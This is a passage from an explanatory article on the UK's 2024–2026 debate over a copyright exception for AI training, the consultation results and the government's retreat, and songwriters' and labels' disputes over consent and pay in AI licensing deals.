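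Meanwhile, companies were buying licences without any change in the law. The assessment counted about 14 major deals in 2024 in which the seller's parent company was British. The buyers were four American companies. Most deals went to large rights holders and seemed to cover mainly material that was private or behind some barrier, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would pay for a song that anyone can play online. The government expected this market to keep growing under existing law. It had told creators in December 2024 that Option 3 would help them get paid, but fifteen months later it concluded that the option's effect on the market "could be positive or negative".

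A larger market might still do little for Gray's members. According to the assessment, it is often unclear whether the deals pay individual freelancers anything. One reported exception, between HarperCollins and Microsoft, gave authors $2,500 per book. The CMM told the government that music makers' consent should be "explicit, specific and meaningful", and that companies should not infer it from "generic terms in old agreements". Those agreements are mostly with labels and publishers, and neither Option 3 nor the existing law would stop a label from relying on one.

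## The government's retreat and what Gray wants instead

Option 3 drew criticism in Parliament on 25 February 2025, the day the consultation closed, when two House of Commons committees wrote to Kyle and Nandy about it. The committees, one covering culture and the other science and technology, had jointly questioned AI start-ups and people from the creative industries earlier that month. *MPs respond to AI, copyright consultation* (Mann, 2025) reports that they wanted fair pay for creative work to underpin relations between the two sectors. They asked for practical steps to reveal what data AI developers were using. They also urged ministers not to press ahead with the opt-out, according to a Guardian story, *Prioritise artists over tech in AI copyright debate, MPs say* (2025). Committees can't block a policy, but the criticism didn't come only from the opposition, since Chi Onwurah, who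 chaired the science committee, was a Labour MP.

The House of Lords resisted for longer. Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, proposed amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was then going through Parliament and mostly dealt with other matters, such as digital identity. Her amendments would have made AI developers disclose the copyright works they had used. The Lords voted for versions of these amendments several times, but the Commons, where Labour had a large majority, removed them each time. Kidron wanted transparency duties without a copyright exception, while ministers wanted to introduce the two together.

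She lost the vote, but the "protracted Parliamentary ping-pong", as Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI* describes it, ended in a compromise. The Act required the technology secretary to publish two documents by 18 March 2026: an economic assessment of all four options, and a report with proposals on technical standards, disclosure, licensing and enforcement. This didn't oblige AI companies to do anything, but ministers now had to compare Option 3 with the alternatives in public. The assessment they eventually published could not show that its benefits would outweigh its costs.

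### What the consultation results can show

DSIT, the technology department, published the first count in its *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* in December 2025. The government had received just over 11,500 responses, about 10,100 through an online form and 1,400 by email. Around 80 officials read them, without using AI. The percentages in the December statement cover only the online form responses. In March 2026 the government published a second set, which also counted preferences expressed by email.

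| Preferred option | Online form only | Form and emails |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1: licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| Option 0: no change | 7% | 10% |
| Option 3: exception with an opt-out | 3% | 3% |
| Option 2: exception without an opt-out | 0.5% | Very low, no figure given |

The 3 per cent figure covers only support for the government's own plan. If Option 2 is included, about 3.5 per cent of those who used the form supported a broad exception of some kind.

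If the percentages in both columns are shares of all the responses counted, around 430 emails favoured Option 1 (tougher rules) and around 440 favoured Option 0 (the existing rules), give or take a hundred each. The emails were therefore much more evenly split between the two than the forms were. Complete Music Update wrote in *UK government must rule out new AI copyright exception* (2025) that the emails probably included most of the companies and trade bodies. This does not help the case for Option 3, because supporters of both other options opposed it. Those two groups also disagreed less than the figures suggest, because many supporters of Option 1 were happy with existing copyright law and mainly wanted transparency duties so that they could enforce it.

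Ed Newton-Rex, the critic of opt-outs, told Complete Music Update that the message "could not be clearer" and that the government "should listen to the people". But a consultation counts only those who choose to respond, so its results don't show what the public as a whole thinks. A poll uses a sample meant to resemble the population, including people who have never thought about copyright. If one in a hundred musicians responds to a consultation, but only one in a hundred thousand other people does, musicians will be heavily overrepresented in the results.

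Organised campaigns widen the gap. More than 3,000 of the responses used template letters or survey answers that interested organisations had handed out. That is a legitimate way to take part, and someone who signs a template may feel strongly, but the number partly reflects how well the organisations reached their members. Each response also counted once, whether it came from one illustrator or from a company with thousands of staff. DSIT itself said that the distribution partly reflected the large response from creators and the creative industries. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured Option 2 or Option 3.

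The results are better evidence of how much political support Option 3 had. Ministers had presented it as a compromise, but the creative industries overwhelmingly rejected it, and several of the large AI developers it was meant to attract wanted a broader exception.

### No preferred option

By then Liz Kendall had replaced Kyle as technology secretary. In January 2026 she conceded to a parliamentary committee that the opt-out was "not a terribly popular preferred option", Pinsent Masons reported. On 18 March, the deadline in the Act, Kendall (2026) published the report and the impact assessment. "We have listened," she said, and the government "no longer has a preferred option" (Press Gazette, *UK government backs down on plan to water down copyright*).

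The report's reasons for the government's retreat included creators' opposition, gaps in the evidence, the pace of change in AI and unresolved court cases abroad. Ministers would not change copyright law until they were confident that reform would meet their objectives.

Songwriters did not get Option 1 either. The UK government proposed no legislation on models trained abroad and no intervention in the licensing market. It offered to work with industry and experts on best practice for transparency, which might inform a later law. One smaller proposal did favour songwriters. The government proposed to end the copyright protection that British law has given since 1988 to some works with no human author. A song made entirely by software would lose that protection, but a songwriter who used AI as a tool would keep her copyright.

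Some press coverage, such as IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026), described the exception as scrapped, but the government had only dropped its preference for it, not ruled it out. Even a government that rules out an exception may later reconsider. Australia announced in October 2025 that it would not introduce a TDM exception, but a year later, according to IBTimes UK, a leaked plan showed it considering one with an opt-out.

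British policy on AI training has not visibly changed since March 2026, and it is unclear who is in charge of it. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and made Kanishka Narayan the first AI minister of Cabinet rank. World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK's first Cabinet-level AI Minister* noted that the appointment left out intellectual property. A letter from Narayan (2026) on AI regulation, dated 23 September, gives his department as the Cabinet Office, while Ian Murray, the minister for the creative industries, is in a different department.

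Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, evidently could not tell either who was now responsible for AI and copyright, and on 13 October she wrote to ask Murray. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked about the government's promised consultation on digital replicas (AI copies of a person's voice or face), which had been scheduled for the summer, and its promised interim report on labelling AI-made content, due in the autumn. She also asked when the government would publish its review of how creators can control their work online. She requested answers by 30 October, and no reply has come to light.

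In *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan petitioned for a legal duty to disclose the works used in training. The government answered by pointing to the same review, and ministers said on 27 August that they would look at best practice on transparency as part of that review. Nobody outside government yet knows whether this will lead to a duty that a songwriter could enforce.

### Who deserves the credit

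Nothing on record shows that Gray changed a minister's mind. He chaired one of the five organisations in the CMM and contributed to its work, but his contribution cannot be separated from everyone else's.

Other opponents were much more visible than Gray. The IBTimes UK headline credits Paul McCartney and Elton John with fighting the plan. Dinenage singled out the same two as "star name critics" in *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026), an interview with the writers' collecting society ALCS. Kidron led the fight in the Lords that ended in the March deadline. Newton-Rex organised a protest album of recordings of silent studios and empty performance spaces. According to IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025), the album's 12 track titles together read "The British Government Must Not Legalise Music Theft To Benefit AI Companies".

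Judging even the famous campaigners' influence involves some guesswork. Ministers had several reasons to retreat, including AI developers' lack of enthusiasm, and no document shows which was decisive. Kidron's contribution is the easiest to establish because it led to a legal obligation.

Elton John, the best-known of these campaigners, now works for the same organisation as Gray. Dork's *Elton John has become the inaugural President of The Ivors Academy* reports that John told songwriters not to let their work be taken from them, "especially by A.I.", and that Gray called him one of the "most passionate and determined champions" of songwriters and composers.

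### Permission from the people who made the music

Gray's remarks suggest a priority other than the fight over Option 3. In January 2025 he had complained that the music industry had not fixed its own problems. At the Ivor Novello Awards on 21 May 2026 he talked about credit. "Every nomination and award tonight is an act of attribution," he said, according to BANG Premier's *Sir Elton John and Thom Yorke honoured at 2026 Ivor Novello Awards* (2026). A song "came from somewhere and belongs to someone", and its writers could be "identified, credited, paid and celebrated". These remarks fit the case for disclosing training data, but the quoted parts mention neither AI nor any policy, and the full text of the speech has not been found.

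The detailed alternative comes from the Council of Music Makers, whose five fundamentals on AI date from 2023. In its December 2024 statement, the council said its demand for explicit consent covered a music-maker's "music, lyrics, likeness or voice". It also wanted fair pay for every music-maker involved when the industry licenses an AI company.

Under this plan, an AI company would need a licence from the label that owns a recording before training on it, as existing law generally requires when the copying takes place in Britain. Before the training began, the label would also need the singer's agreement to that particular use, even if she had signed over her rights years ago.

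The second permission goes beyond the "gold-standard" copyright framework that the CMM says it wants to keep. Under that framework, a songwriter who has assigned her rights usually has no veto. To get the second permission, the CMM would have to persuade companies to change their contracts or Parliament to change the law.

The history of streaming helps explain the demand. According to Complete Music Update's *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* (2026), the major labels and Spotify largely devised the streaming business in the late 2000s without consulting anyone else. Those arrangements were more than a decade old when Gray began campaigning against them. The majors sometimes tell musicians that questions of consent and pay should wait while new business models develop. Creators' groups want to settle those questions first, while the terms can still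 be negotiated.

Gray's side has had some success with voluntary agreements. In July 2025 the major labels agreed, in a deal ministers helped arrange, to pay songwriters a daily allowance for attending writing sessions. Without one, a songwriter can work all day on a song and earn nothing unless somebody releases it. The allowance is small compared with a share of AI revenue, but the labels agreed to it without a new law, and songwriters had campaigned for it, much as Gray had recommended in his "polite noise" speech two months earlier.

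### The labels' answer

AI licensing has since turned this into an open dispute. The creators' letter of June 2026 had 31 signatories, including the Ivors Academy, though early reports said 29. By then labels and publishers had announced deals with Spotify and the AI music companies Suno, Udio and KLAY. Complete Music Update reports that the majors had promised to get an artist's consent before cloning her voice, and a writer's consent for AI remixes. They were not seeking general consent before licensing music for training.

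The signatories wanted a right to refuse and a clear statement of what percentage would go to the creator, the label or publisher, and the AI company. In *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals*, published by the European Music Managers Alliance (EMMA), which organised the letter, they said a proper request would specify the rights and uses involved, the safeguards, how long the permission lasted and how to withdraw it.

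In a comment printed by Music Week, Annabella Coldrick of the Music Managers Forum told the labels: "These rights are not yours to sell." The letter also said that in most cases the rights being traded belonged to artists and songwriters. That argument is persuasive for a singer's voice and likeness. It has some force for moral rights, such as the right to object to derogatory treatment of a work, which British law lets an author waive but not transfer. The ownership claim is weak for recordings, which labels often own, and for songs whose writers have assigned them to a publisher, though creators still have a good argument about fairness in those cases.

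The IFPI, which represents record companies worldwide, replied that its members were "leading the fight" for artists' and songwriters' rights by suing infringers, pushing for legislation and developing licences that would return money to musicians. It asked the music community to stay united against the "wholesale theft" of songs by technology companies. Universal had defended itself in similar terms earlier that month, after the American Federation of Musicians took legal action against it and Warner over musicians' compensation in connection with their lawsuits against AI firms. Universal said it was "striking responsible AI licensing agreements" so that artists and songwriters got paid. Warner said it was establishing guardrails on behalf of artists everywhere. No separate reply from music publishers has come to light.

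The labels have a point about the lawsuits, which few songwriters could afford to bring. But the letter's question was about labels, and the IFPI responded about AI companies instead. The IFPI also didn't explain why a singer should have a say over her voice but not over the recording of it.

A label could have argued, more practically, that a training licence may cover a huge catalogue and that asking every writer and performer on every track would take years. The CMM's principle implies that if one session guitarist can't be found, the whole song must be left out of the licence unless his consent is already on file.

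Some labels may be addressing that problem by writing consent into record contracts. Music Business Worldwide's *Irving Azoff's Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against misuse* cites an April 2026 Billboard report that clauses giving labels the right to use recordings for AI training had begun to appear in contracts, particularly in Germany and France. A new artist who signs one has formally given explicit consent, but she may have signed because she had no other offer.
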